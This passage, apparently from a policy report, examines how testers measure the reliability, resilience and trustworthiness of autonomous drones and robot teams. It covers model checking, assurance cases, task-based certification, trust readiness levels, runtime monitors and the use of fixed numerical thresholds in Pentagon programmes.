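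Assume-guarantee reasoning is a more careful way to combine parts. An engineer proves that one part works if the others behave in a stated way, then proves that they do. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) presents a version that allows for uncertain probabilities, so the engineer can leave the detection rate as an unknown in a formula. The engineer still needs field data to find out what values the detection rate can take.

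### Small robots in a culvert

By October 2013, Giampapa's group was running experiments to validate the approach with Kilobots, simple robots that move on two vibrating motors and exchange infrared signals over a few inches. The group wanted to predict, from measurements of individual Kilobots, how many to send into a culvert to look for a mine, and in what order. *Optimizing Robotic Team Performance with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Chaki, Giampapa and colleagues, 2014) reported the results.

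Two stationary Kilobots represented the mine and the base station. The others set off into the culvert, and any that picked up the mine's signal turned round and began broadcasting that they had found it. The rest turned round after two minutes. The researchers ran this experiment 190 times with physical robots and observed seven distinct behaviours. They then adjusted a simulator by hand until it reproduced all seven, and did the remaining work in simulation.

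To build the Markov chains, they divided the culvert into a grid of 3 by 8 squares and time into steps of 20 seconds. They simulated each of the seven Kilobots 30 times for each possible turning time and counted how often it moved from one state to another. They then used PRISM to predict the results for ten teams of three, chosen at random from the 210 possible combinations of team and release order. The table compares four of these predictions with the averages of 30 simulations of the whole team. The ranges are 90% intervals.

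| Team, in order of release | Base learns of the mine: predicted | Simulated | Robots that return: predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.96 (0.91–0.99) | 1.00 | 2.17 (1.97–2.38) | 2.20 |
| 4, 6, 1 | 0.96 (0.91–0.99) | 0.97 | 1.23 (1.14–1.33) | 1.67 |
| 7, 3, 5 | 0.83 (0.72–0.92) | 0.70 | 0.85 (0.73–0.94) | 0.70 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 | 0.29 (0.19–0.38) | 0.43 |

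All ten teams found the mine in every simulation, as predicted, but the team of Kilobots 5, 6 and 7 never reported it to the base. That team's success rate would be 100% if success means finding the mine and 0% if it means reporting the mine to the base, and both definitions are reasonable.

Chaki and colleagues conclude that the predictions were close and that most of the simulated results fell within the intervals. That is true of 22 of the 30 comparisons, but ten of those concern finding the mine, which every team always did. Only 12 of the other 20 fell within the interval. Some misses are expected because an average of 30 simulations is itself uncertain, but chance looks like a less likely explanation for the results of the three teams, out of ten, that included both Kilobot 1 and Kilobot 6. For all three, the model underestimated the number of returning robots by between 0.34 and 0.44.

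The intervals account only for error from the limited number of runs behind each chain. The researchers drew 200 slightly different chains consistent with the runs, checked each one with PRISM, and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. They acknowledge that the robots might not fit a Markov chain at all, or that the model might leave out something that affects them. They leave the error from dividing up time and space to future work.

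Some events can't happen in the model. The researchers assumed that the robots affect one another only through messages, so the probability of a collision is zero. If a robot never reached a certain state in the runs, the robot can never leave that state in the basic chain.

Team size was also a limit. PRISM took about 2 seconds for a team of two robots and 42 seconds for a team of six, but with seven it ran out of memory on a computer with 4 GB. A modern computer would handle more robots, though each extra one multiplies the number of states. Konur and colleagues had earlier saved memory by treating robots as identical and counting how many were in each state. For six search drones over 200 squares, this would reduce 64 trillion arrangements to about 96 billion, but the model would no longer record which drone had a weak battery.

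### Predicting a team from measured behaviour

The Carnegie Mellon researchers developed a companion method that does not require a chain of states. Earlier work on robot reliability had concentrated on broken parts. For example, *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) calculated the probability that a team carrying spare components would complete its mission. But a robot with no broken parts can still drift off its line and leave a strip of ground unscanned.

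In *A Reliability Analysis Technique for Estimating Sequentially Coordinated Multirobot Mission Performance*, Porter, Cheung and colleagues (2013) tested robots' elementary behaviours one at a time, then searched for combinations of physical features and simple performance measures that predicted how well robots would perform when they worked one after another. The prediction is a conditional probability, such as the probability of detecting a mine given that the ground is gravel.

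A tester using this method would first calculate the chance that at least one of the two robots scanning the same cell detects the mine on each kind of ground, which is 0.9999 on sand and 0.9639 on gravel. The average is 0.982, lower than the 0.99 obtained by assuming independence. The method gives the right answer because the tester recorded the kind of ground. If detection also depended on soil moisture and nobody had measured it, the result would again be too high.

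According to Giampapa, the best predictions came from estimates based on features such as whether a mine was present, the type of terrain, and whether a robot's role helped it keep track of its position. Knowing its position mattered more to a robot's overall performance than the quality of its mine sensor. The researchers had hypotheses about why the robots misbehaved, but testing them was beyond the project's scope. They found they could still work with the robots because they knew how often and where errors occurred. Knowing this is also useful to a tester who can't explain how a machine-learning model works, as long as the next site resembles the test sites.

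The two methods can work together. Giampapa (2014) describes using the measured performance of individual robots as the input to probabilistic model checking.

### Newer models of drones and swarms

When a model has too many states for an exact calculation, engineers can use statistical model checking, which runs the model many times with random draws and counts how often the property holds. About 4,600 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many states there are. Very rare failures still require far more runs, because the zero-failure rule applies to simulated runs as well as real ones.

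Statistical checking can be fast enough to use during a mission. Gu, Hunt and colleagues built models that help a human operator predict whether a swarm will complete its task. Their approximate predictions took at most a second, with an error within 2%. An operator who saw the probability of success fall from 0.9 to 0.6 after losing two drones could send out the ground party early. But even a precise calculation will give a wrong prediction if fog is slowing the drones and the model doesn't account for it.

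*AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical checking to full models of robot control systems built on ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. Engineers can include the robot's decision logic in the format it already uses, which reduces the risk of translation mistakes. The program converts everything into a network of Markov decision processes, which are like Markov chains except that some steps are chosen rather than random.

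Choices are useful for modelling an opponent. If smugglers can cross by day or by night, an exact checker can compute the coastguard's lowest detection rate over all the smugglers' options. The tester doesn't have to guess how often they will cross at night, but the model has to include every option they have.

*Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* models a similar search drone, which follows a fixed path over a grid and looks for objects. The model's numbers came from a simulation, and the researchers compared PRISM's approach with repeated random simulation. This comparison can reveal mistakes in the model checking, but not in the simulation that supplied the numbers.

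*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models an inspection robot in PRISM with two linked modules. One covers the route, the battery and radiation readings, and the other is a safety controller that limits the robot's speed. The probability of entering a forbidden zone at each step is an input, and the model can't show whether its value is right. At 1% per step, a robot without the controller would have an 18% chance of entering the zone at least once in 20 steps, and at 2% it would have a 33% chance.

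*ScenicProver* (2025) uses simulations to calculate a lower bound, a probability that the system should at least reach. Its drone example has to keep at least 1 metre from a wall and the floor, and comes with a list of assumed limits, including:

- a satellite position error of no more than 1.5 metres where reception is poor
- a horizontal wind of no more than 6 metres per second for the system that estimates the drone's position from its camera and motion sensors
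- a crosswind of no more than 5 metres per second, and a vertical wind of no more than 2, for the drone to carry out its commands properly.

A tester can use a wind gauge at the site to check whether these limits hold. If gusts there often reach 8 metres per second, the bound doesn't apply.

Other researchers have tried to allow for conditions that differ from those in the training data. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) tests such a method on a simulated drone swarm flying among 14 obstacles. The swarm's reference speed changed by less than 2%, from 6 in the training data to 5.9 in the test, which is a much easier test than a move from a clear June to a foggy December.

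Outdoor flights are rarer in this work, and they don't always test the probabilities. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports 140 outdoor flights in six deployments, but its method checks that no two drones can collide by calculating which positions each could reach. It does not compute a probability.

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) models battles between swarms. It notes that physical experiments can show that drones fly, sense and communicate as the model assumes, but do not by themselves validate the assumed probability of losing a drone. Validating it requires counting losses under realistic conditions.

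### A complete definition of a narrower quantity

A model-checking result has all four parts of a quantitative definition. The query specifies the property, the unit is probability, the calculation is the procedure, and the model specifies the conditions. No official definition of emergent behaviour, trust, reliability or resilience is as complete.

Engineers can write some of those properties as queries. For resilience, they could require a probability of at least 0.95 that the team returns to two-thirds of its normal search rate within one minute of losing any two drones. For emergent behaviour, they could calculate the probability that four or more drones spend a whole minute over the same square. This could reveal a crowding risk that nobody had noticed in the drones' rules, but only if somebody thought to check for crowding. Another rescue service could choose three squares or five minutes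 instead and get a different probability from the same model.

Trust is harder to include. A model could contain the rates at which the operator accepts right and wrong labels, but these measure reliance rather than trust, and they may change after the first false alarm.

The probability also applies only to the model. If the model leaves out gusts, the computed risk of a gust throwing one drone into another is zero, however long the program runs. Giampapa also considers results from test arenas and field trials insufficient by themselves, because testers need to understand the assumptions and their limits too.

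A model can help a tester decide which assumptions to check first. In the invented mine-clearing mission, a team of three with a detection probability of 0.90 and a defusal probability of 0.95 succeeds 34% of the time. The success rate falls to 32% if the true defusal probability is 0.90, but to 19% if the true detection probability is 0.85. A tester with a limited supply of practice mines should therefore use most of them to measure detection, on both sand and gravel.

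## What do testers use when there is no agreed number?

Someone has to decide whether a rescue service should buy six real drones, and the evidence will be incomplete even if it includes a probability computed from a model. Testers can help by setting out the reasons for relying on the drones in a written argument, certifying the drones for one task at a time, placing them on a readiness scale, or fitting a monitor that takes over before a drone does something dangerous.

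### An assurance case for the search drones

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. The practice has roots in British workplace safety. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, recount that a British committee in the 1970s found that people followed detailed safety rules without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date before or soon after they took effect. Britain therefore made operators assess their own risks and explain why their precautions were good enough. Oil and gas companies, railways and the defence industry now use assurance cases.

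DoD recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems. In an assurance case, the tester states a top claim, breaks it into subclaims specific enough to support with evidence, and explains why the evidence supports them. For a team of search drones, the top claim might be that, on open hillside by day, the team flags a missing walker within 40 minutes in at least 90% of searches.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
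|---|---|
| The team is good enough on the trial hillsides | 29 searches for a dummy, all successful |
| The trials resemble real searches | A comparison of the trial sites and weather with five years of callout records |
| The drones in service run the software that the testers flew | Version records, and a rule that any update reopens the case |

The argument is that 29 searches without a failure support a reliability of 0.90, and that this figure applies to real searches if the conditions and software are the same.

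The tester then looks for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Suppose every dummy wore an orange jacket, while many missing walkers wear brown. The tester can fly more searches with dummies in brown jackets, or narrow the top claim to walkers in bright clothing. Either response improves the case, but somebody still has to judge whether the trials resemble real searches closely enough. The case doesn't measure anything itself, but it lets a reviewer see where judgements were made, which a success rate of 29 out of 29 does not.

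### Putting a figure on the argument

DoD warns that it can be hard to assess overall confidence in an assurance case. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat confidence in a claim as an assessor's subjective probability that it is true. Suppose an assessor gives the three subclaims above 0.90, 0.80 and 0.98. If they are independent, confidence in the top claim is at least

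0.90 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 0.71

If the doubts may be correlated, the assessor can add them up. Doubts of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.02 total 0.32, which leaves a confidence of at least 0.68. This is the assessor's confidence that the team's reliability reaches 0.90, not the reliability itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations but no longer recommend them for general use, because confidence shrinks with every layer of the argument, almost regardless of its content. If the assessor replaced the subclaim about resemblance with ten subclaims, on wind, light, slope and so on, and gave each 0.95, their product would be only 0.60. Their new method takes account of why a claim has several subclaims, so two different kinds of evidence for the same claim, such as testing a program and analysing its code, can raise confidence instead of lowering it.

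Graydon and Holloway, at NASA, had examined twelve earlier techniques and found implausible results for nine. One example was an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards, although the evidence for one was very poor. One technique gave the main claim a score of 0.765, which counted as acceptable. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.079. With another technique, reducing confidence that engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that a system was safe only from 90% to 86%. They also complained that the proposals rarely explained how to use the result, so a reader told that confidence is 80% doesn't know whether that is enough.

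Bloomfield and Rushby say their method is not susceptible to these counterexamples. They also rely less on the number. Assessors calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic of the argument and dealt with the defeaters, and they use it mainly to see where more evidence would be worth gathering. This use is sensible. For example, a rescue service could learn from the figures above that it should study its callout records before flying more trials. But a method can avoid the known counterexamples and still give wrong figures. Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence that different assessors get similar results, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

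*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Respondents doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The only respondent with a positive opinion of the quantitative methods had used them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

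*Certus* (2025) offers a compromise in which assessors write "high" or "very low" and a program combines the words using fuzzy sets, which allow vague boundaries. However, both words and numbers can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, when decision-makers understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways, and the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on risk figures although engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather.

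### Certifying one task at a time

DoD proposes task-based certification for autonomous systems, in which testers certify a system for a limited set of tasks and add more as it matures. They judge whether the system can do a whole task in the setting where people will use it, rather than passing or failing it on each requirement. To do this, they break the task into subtasks, write realistic scenarios and choose measures such as accuracy, time and safety.

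The search drones might earn a certificate for open hillside by day, then for dusk, then for woodland. The rescue service could start using them after the first certificate, and operators would know that nobody had yet shown that the drones could search woodland well. This could help operators match their trust to the task.

Each certificate still needs its own clean searches, and separate certificates for dusk and strong wind don't cover the two together. The tester also can't certify a task from its subtasks alone. If a search has four subtasks and the drones succeed at each 95% of the time, they complete all four in only 81% of searches, assuming the failures are independent.

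DoD concedes that judging performance can be subjective, particularly when a task involves complex decisions. Suppose a drone stops searching a slope halfway through because the wind is rising. One examiner may pass it for prudence, and another may fail it for not finishing the search. They could agree beforehand that a drone should leave when the wind reaches 12 metres per second, but then they would be testing whether it follows that rule and would learn little about its decisions in situations the rule doesn't cover.

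Testers can use human performance as a less arbitrary standard. For example, they might require the drones to find the dummy as often as a trained ground party does on the same hillside. DoD recommends such comparisons, but notes that a suitable human standard may not exist and that some standards need an expert to interpret them. It also expects certification standards to change as the technology improves, so a certificate for searching at dusk could mean something different in two years, and a buyer would have to check which standard each team of drones had met.

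### Readiness levels for trust

NASA began developing technology readiness levels in the 1970s to describe how mature a technology was. On the nine-level scale it adopted in the 1990s, level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles, and level 9 means that the technology has worked on real missions. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) argue that this scale assumes human controllers, whose trustworthiness doesn't automatically transfer to a machine. They propose separate scales for an autonomous system's readiness and for trust.

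| Trust level | Whose approval it requires | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | The expected performance of the concept |
| 2 | Designer | Performance on the task, which must be understandable |
| 3 | Tester | Performance on the task |
| 4 | Tester | Performance in several conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5 | Operator | Performance in a simulated environment |
| 6 | Operator | Performance in a relevant environment |
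| 7 | Operator | Performance in the operational environment |
| 8 | Operator | Performance in several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | All operators | Performance in several conditions |

From level 3 upwards, the people concerned must find the performance both acceptable and understandable. A system moves up when a tester approves it after its designer has, then when an operator does, and finally when the whole community of operators does. It also moves up when the same kind of person approves it in more demanding conditions. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a neural network steers one spacecraft to dock with another. Operators judge it on a surrogate on the ground at level 5, on the flight hardware at level 6 and in orbit at level 7.

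The levels are in order, but the steps between them have no fixed size. One designer may be able to move a system from level 1 to level 2 in an afternoon with a simulation, while moving it from level 8 to level 9 means persuading every operator. So it makes no sense to say that a system at level 8 is trusted twice as much as one at level 4, or to average the levels of two systems.

A level also records who has accepted a system, rather than how much they trust it. An operator who barely accepts the drones in service and one who relies on them completely could both put them at level 7. Universal acceptance is easier to reach with fewer people, so drones that satisfy all three of their operators could reach level 9 while drones that satisfy 39 of 40 stayed at level 8. And since the scale doesn't define "acceptable", a strict rescue service and a lenient one could place the same drones at different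 levels. A trust questionnaire has a more detailed scale, but doesn't record whether the respondent has seen the system fail.

Hobbs and colleagues associate high trust in an unready system with over-confidence, and low trust in a ready one with under-confidence. The warning is useful when the two levels are far apart. But trust level 6 and readiness level 6 are on different scales, so equal numbers don't mean that trust is well calibrated. The readiness scale also needs some correction. Software at level 6 must comply with all flight standards, yet one criterion for level 7 requires only early prototypes. That criterion repeats the wording of level 3, probably because of a copying error. The researchers call the levels a starting point and ask for reports of any problems with using them.

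### A monitor and a fallback

With runtime assurance, engineers put a simple monitor between the complicated software and the machine. DoD describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" that can intervene and guide the system to a safe condition. NASA uses the idea on Mars, where the Curiosity rover's software checks the vehicle eight times a second as it drives and stops it if, for example, it tilts beyond a set limit.

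Suppose the search area borders a busy road, and the drones must never cross the boundary. They fly at up to 8 metres per second. The monitor and brakes take up to half a second to react, during which a drone travels 4 metres. If it then slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs another 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 metres to stop. The position reading may be wrong by 3 metres, so the monitor should order the drone to brake and hover when it appears to be 4 + 8 + 3 = 15 metres from the boundary.

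The drone will then stop in time whatever commands the search software sends. To show this, the tester has to verify the monitor's short program and check the speed, reaction time, braking and position error. Nobody has to understand how the search software chooses its route, or retest it for this purpose after each update, as long as the update can't change the monitor.

The result depends on those four figures. If a tailwind halves the drone's braking, it needs 16 metres to stop instead of 8 and could cross the boundary by up to 8 metres. Model checking has a similar weakness.

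*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) explains several designs engineers can choose between. A switching design replaces the software's command with a backup, such as hovering. A filtering design changes the command as little as necessary, perhaps turning the drone to fly along the boundary. Filters can handle several limits at once, while switches usually handle one or a few and may intervene more often than they need to. Instead of hovering, a drone could also switch to a simple back-and-forth pattern and finish the search, though probably more slowly.

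Engineers still have to use judgement when they choose the limits and the fallback. DoD says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it while the system is running is a significant challenge. Six drones form 15 pairs that must keep apart, and a drone that brakes at the boundary may stop in front of another. Hovering is a safe fallback near a road but not when the battery is almost empty. Engineers can widen the margins, but the drones will then search less ground.

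The monitor also doesn't check whether the team finds anyone. It would record no violation if six drones hovered over the launch site until their batteries ran low, because they would never cross the boundary.

### A satellite that points itself

The 2026 framework combines a monitor with increasingly realistic stages of testing, tied to technology readiness levels. Hobbs and colleagues want to close a "trust gap", in which people don't trust autonomous spacecraft enough to test them in orbit but can't gain that trust without such tests.

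Engineers test the software in simple simulations, then in detailed ones. Next, they run it on the flight processor, connected to a simulator that responds to each decision, before adding real sensors and motors. Robots can also imitate the spacecraft's movements in a laboratory. In flight, a watchdog program predicts when the software is about to perform badly, and a guardrail (the researchers' name for runtime assurance) keeps the software within its limits.

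The researchers applied this to a neural network that points a small satellite. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with flight hardware, but skipped the robots because the network did no sensing of its own. In the processor tests, they found that the pointing commands were calculated incorrectly and came too quickly for the satellite to settle between them.

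In orbit, the satellite stayed clear of the Sun, but after about 1,250 seconds it was more than 30 degrees off target. The network had turned the satellite away because the Sun was approaching, so whether this was a failure depends on which requirement matters more. The watchdog's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite passed the 30-degree limit. This is encouraging, but a single event can't show how often the watchdog would miss a problem or give a false alarm.

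The ground tests matched the flight closely, but the researchers made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position. They say that tests before a flight mainly help to show trends and likely limits. There were also few tests. Even if all eight hardware tests had gone perfectly, they would support a reliability of only about 0.69. The researchers left a full analysis of the guardrail to later work, so the case study gives little evidence of how well the fallback performs.

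### What each practice leaves unmeasured

The table compares what the four practices can do for the rescue service.

| Practice | Emergent behaviour | Trust | Reliability | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | Records how testers looked for it | Gives reasons to trust the drones, but doesn't measure the operator's trust | Explains why a test result should hold in use | Explains what recovery tests show |
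| Task-based certification | Reveals it if it spoils a task during the test | Tells operators which tasks to trust the drones with | Gives a success rate for each task, if testers count | Covers only the disturbances in the scenarios |
| Trust readiness levels | Not addressed directly | Record who accepts the drones, but not how strongly | Require "acceptable" performance, with no figure | Require acceptance where errors occur, but no recovery time |
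| Runtime assurance | Stops it if it crosses a set limit | May increase trust, but doesn't measure it | Supports a claim about one limit, but not about finding walkers | Provides a safe response to some failures, but doesn't measure recovery |

Runtime assurance has an advantage with emergent behaviour, because the monitor can stop a drone at the boundary even if nobody foresaw why it would go there. But if all six drones crowd over one gully while keeping a safe distance from one another, they cross no limit, so the monitor does not intervene. After seeing this, the rescue service could add a limit of three drones to each part of the hillside. The monitor would then prevent the crowding, even when crowding would help the search.

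## Would fixed numerical thresholds help or harm testing?

The limit of three drones to each part of the hillside is a fixed number that is easy to test but can do harm. In its September 2025 guidebook, DoD argues more broadly against fixed numbers and advises policy writers to specify outcomes, decisions and processes instead. But it also complains at length about requirements that nobody can test.

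### Moving targets and Goodhart's law

DoD's simpler objection is that specific metrics become outdated as technology improves, sometimes very quickly. Suppose a 2020 rule required person-detecting software to find 80% of the people in a standard set of photographs. If every product now finds 97%, they all pass, and the rule doesn't help a buyer choose between drones.

The other objection is Goodhart's law, which DoD quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a rescue service might notice that teams that photograph more of the hillside find more walkers, and so require 95% coverage within 40 minutes. A manufacturer whose drones cover only 85% could meet the requirement by doubling their flying height, because each picture would cover a strip about twice as wide. But a walker would appear in a quarter as many pixels, and the software might miss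 them. Coverage predicted success only while everyone flew at about the same height, and the requirement gave the manufacturer a reason to fly higher. An engineer told to raise coverage might make this change in good faith.

A threshold also encourages people to aim just above or just below it. DoD's example is a compute threshold, which applies extra rules to AI models developed with more than a set amount of computation. A developer can avoid the rules by stopping just short of that amount, even if the resulting model is as risky as one just over it.

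DoD cites a 2022 paper on Goodhart's law by Stumborg and colleagues at the Center for Naval Analyses as a source of defence cases, but doesn't describe any of those cases. DoD's own argument relies on the general principle and on one rule that it describes as having avoided the problem.

### A threshold in words

That rule is Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Whether a weapon needs senior review therefore depends on what it does, not on a score. If it does, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it.

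DoD considers this approach successful because the 2012 directive needed only minor changes in 2023, after a decade of rapid progress in AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so officials had had little chance to find faults in the procedure. In August 2023, a defence official said that the department had started the process but that the details were classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it has worked since.

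Developers can design systems to get around verbal definitions as well as numerical thresholds. Suppose a drone finds a vehicle by itself, shows it on a screen and attacks if a soldier presses a button within two seconds. The developer could argue that the drone is semi-autonomous because the soldier selects the target, even if tired soldiers press the button every time. But a reviewer applying a verbal definition can still ask what the button is for, whereas a value of 94.9 falls below a threshold of 95 whatever the reason.

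Verbal definitions can also go out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is now a weapon system in its own right. It says the definition should cover that software as well as the drone that delivers the explosive.

The definitions also matter outside testing. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the action unprecedented. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions came up in the February dispute.

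On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September. No news of a revised version had appeared by October, though the Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

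DoD recommends regular reviews because nobody can predict how technology will change. But these reviews also weaken its first objection to numerical thresholds, since officials who review a rule every year can update a figure as easily as a definition. The reviews would do less to address Goodhart's law, because manufacturers could optimise for each year's figure.

### What testers lose without numbers

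The directive also shows how leaving numbers out can lead testers to disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the directive's requirement that a weapon's interface be "readily understandable to trained operators". If 17 of 20 trained soldiers can correctly explain what the weapon will do next, one tester might pass the interface and another might fail it, and both would be following the directive.

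DoD has the same difficulty with its five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems should be reliable. It concedes that the principles lack clear, established standards for testing and that agencies may interpret them differently. It also says that effective testing is nearly impossible when the requirements are problematic.

Vague wording also makes contracts hard to enforce. If a rescue service orders drones that "search reliably in rain" and the drones miss a test dummy in 4 of 20 wet searches, the manufacturer can reply that 80% is reliable for rain. If the contract specifies 90% and defines rain, the two sides can still dispute the weather records or whether 20 searches are enough, but not the required success rate.

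A numerical requirement may also help a tester get the necessary data. DoD lists the availability and adequacy of data among its problems. A buyer who specifies the measure before signing the contract can require the manufacturer to hand over the logs needed to calculate it, while one who asks later may have to pay extra for them or do without them.

A measured success rate can be useful without a pass mark. DoD gives the example of an autonomous system that is in high demand for an upcoming combat operation. The system hasn't been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but deploying it immediately could save lives. Suppose that it has succeeded in 80% of trials and a fixed threshold requires 90%. The threshold would keep it out of the operation, even if the alternative were to send soldiers who would succeed 60% of the time and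 risk their lives. The commander would still want to know the 80% figure, and that it doesn't cover the untested conditions.

Much of the disagreement is about whether numerical thresholds belong in policy or in the requirements for individual programmes. DoD objects to metrics in policy, which may apply to every programme for years. It still wants measurable requirements for individual programmes, though it says developmental testers have often had little involvement in writing them. A numerical requirement in one contract can suit one drone and its mission, and the buyer can change it in the next contract.

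Buyers can't compare programmes when each contract sets its own numbers. To make comparison possible, testers need at least a common measuring procedure, though not a common pass mark. Goodhart's law would still apply without a pass mark, because manufacturers who know how buyers will rank them have a reason to aim for a higher rank.

### The drone leaderboard

The Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion American effort to buy more than 200,000 small one-way attack drones, which pilots steer using an onboard camera. Its four competitions are called Gauntlets. Twenty-six manufacturers entered the first in February 2026, and 11 won. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the Pentagon published a leaderboard based on each manufacturer's industrial capacity and readiness, its drone's performance on missions, and ratings by the soldiers who operated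 the drone.

A buyer would want to know about mission performance, industrial capacity and soldiers' ratings, but how drones rank on a combined score depends on the weight given to each. The table shows two invented drones, each with marks out of 100. In the first total, mission performance counts for 60% and the other two measures for 20% each. In the second, mission performance and industrial capacity count for 40% each and soldiers' ratings for 20%.

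| | Mission performance | Industrial capacity | Soldiers' ratings | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 90 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Drone B | 75 | 90 | 70 | 77 | 80 |

Drone A scores higher under the first set of weights and drone B under the second. The second set might suit a department that wants tens of thousands of drones quickly, but a unit that needs only 50 would probably prefer drone A. A buyer who sees only the combined scores can't tell which drone performed better on the missions.

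None of the leaderboard's components directly measures emergent behaviour, trust, reliability or resilience. A drone loses marks if it breaks down during a mission, but a single mark for mission performance can't separate breakdowns from poor aim. Soldiers' ratings may reflect trust, but they don't show whether the soldiers trust the drone when they should. If each pilot flies one drone, the missions can't show how a large group of autonomous drones would behave. Unless an opponent jams the radio link during the competition, a drone could lead the board and still be useless against an enemy who jams it.

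Chance also affects the ranking. Suppose 26 equally good drones each make ten attacks, each with an 80% chance of success. On average, about three drones would hit all ten targets and about three would hit six or fewer. The leaderboard would show a clear gap between the top and the bottom, although the drones were identical. More attacks would reduce this effect, but a one-way drone can make only one.

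According to Alaska Native News, 49 companies brought 79 systems to the qualifier for the second Gauntlet, with 20 drones per company. If a company's 20 drones were all the same model and all succeeded, the zero-failure rule would support a reliability of only about 0.86. Each entrant in the second Gauntlet itself must bring 120 drones, and 120 successes would support a reliability of about 0.975. Twenty successes would be consistent with more than 8,000 failures in an order of 60,000 drones, and 120 successes with about 1,500.

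The second Gauntlet adds night operations and more complex urban and confined spaces, so scores from the two rounds aren't directly comparable. The programme also aims to cut the price per drone from $5,000 to about $3,000. Competition may lower costs without reducing quality, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to save money on anything the missions don't test, such as durability in damp winter storage.

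The competition has helped the Pentagon buy drones quickly. The Pentagon ordered 30,000 after the first Gauntlet and planned to order another 60,000 in September. Without a common test, officials would have had to rely more heavily on manufacturers' claims. But orders and deliveries don't show that the leaderboard identified the best drones. Someone would have to compare how often high-ranked and low-ranked drones hit their targets in service, and the programme's published totals don't include hit rates. Even a later comparison might cover only the winners, because the Pentagon has less reason to buy drones that lost.

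### Causes inside the Pentagon

Some of the obstacles to better measures are institutional. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of what slows military adoption of AI. He draws on interviews and his experience as an Army aviation officer. He counts testing, evaluation and oversight among the barriers, but recommends modernising them rather than eliminating them. He wants more investment in test environments and in red teams, which play the enemy, as well as clear minimum requirements for developing systems and making them work together. He warns that deeply cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption, because AI use will ultimately depend on trust.

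Hegseth had already ordered large staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office in May 2025. The office oversees operational testing across the armed forces, so its staff are well placed to notice when two programmes calculate reliability differently. A smaller staff has less time to make such comparisons.

The office that helps teach programmes about the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines is also understaffed. It had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to a report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the auditors' survey of ten officials, each involved with a different AI project. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three didn't know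 whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, testers cannot check whether a trial score predicts performance in service. The ten projects were a small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some were at an early stage.

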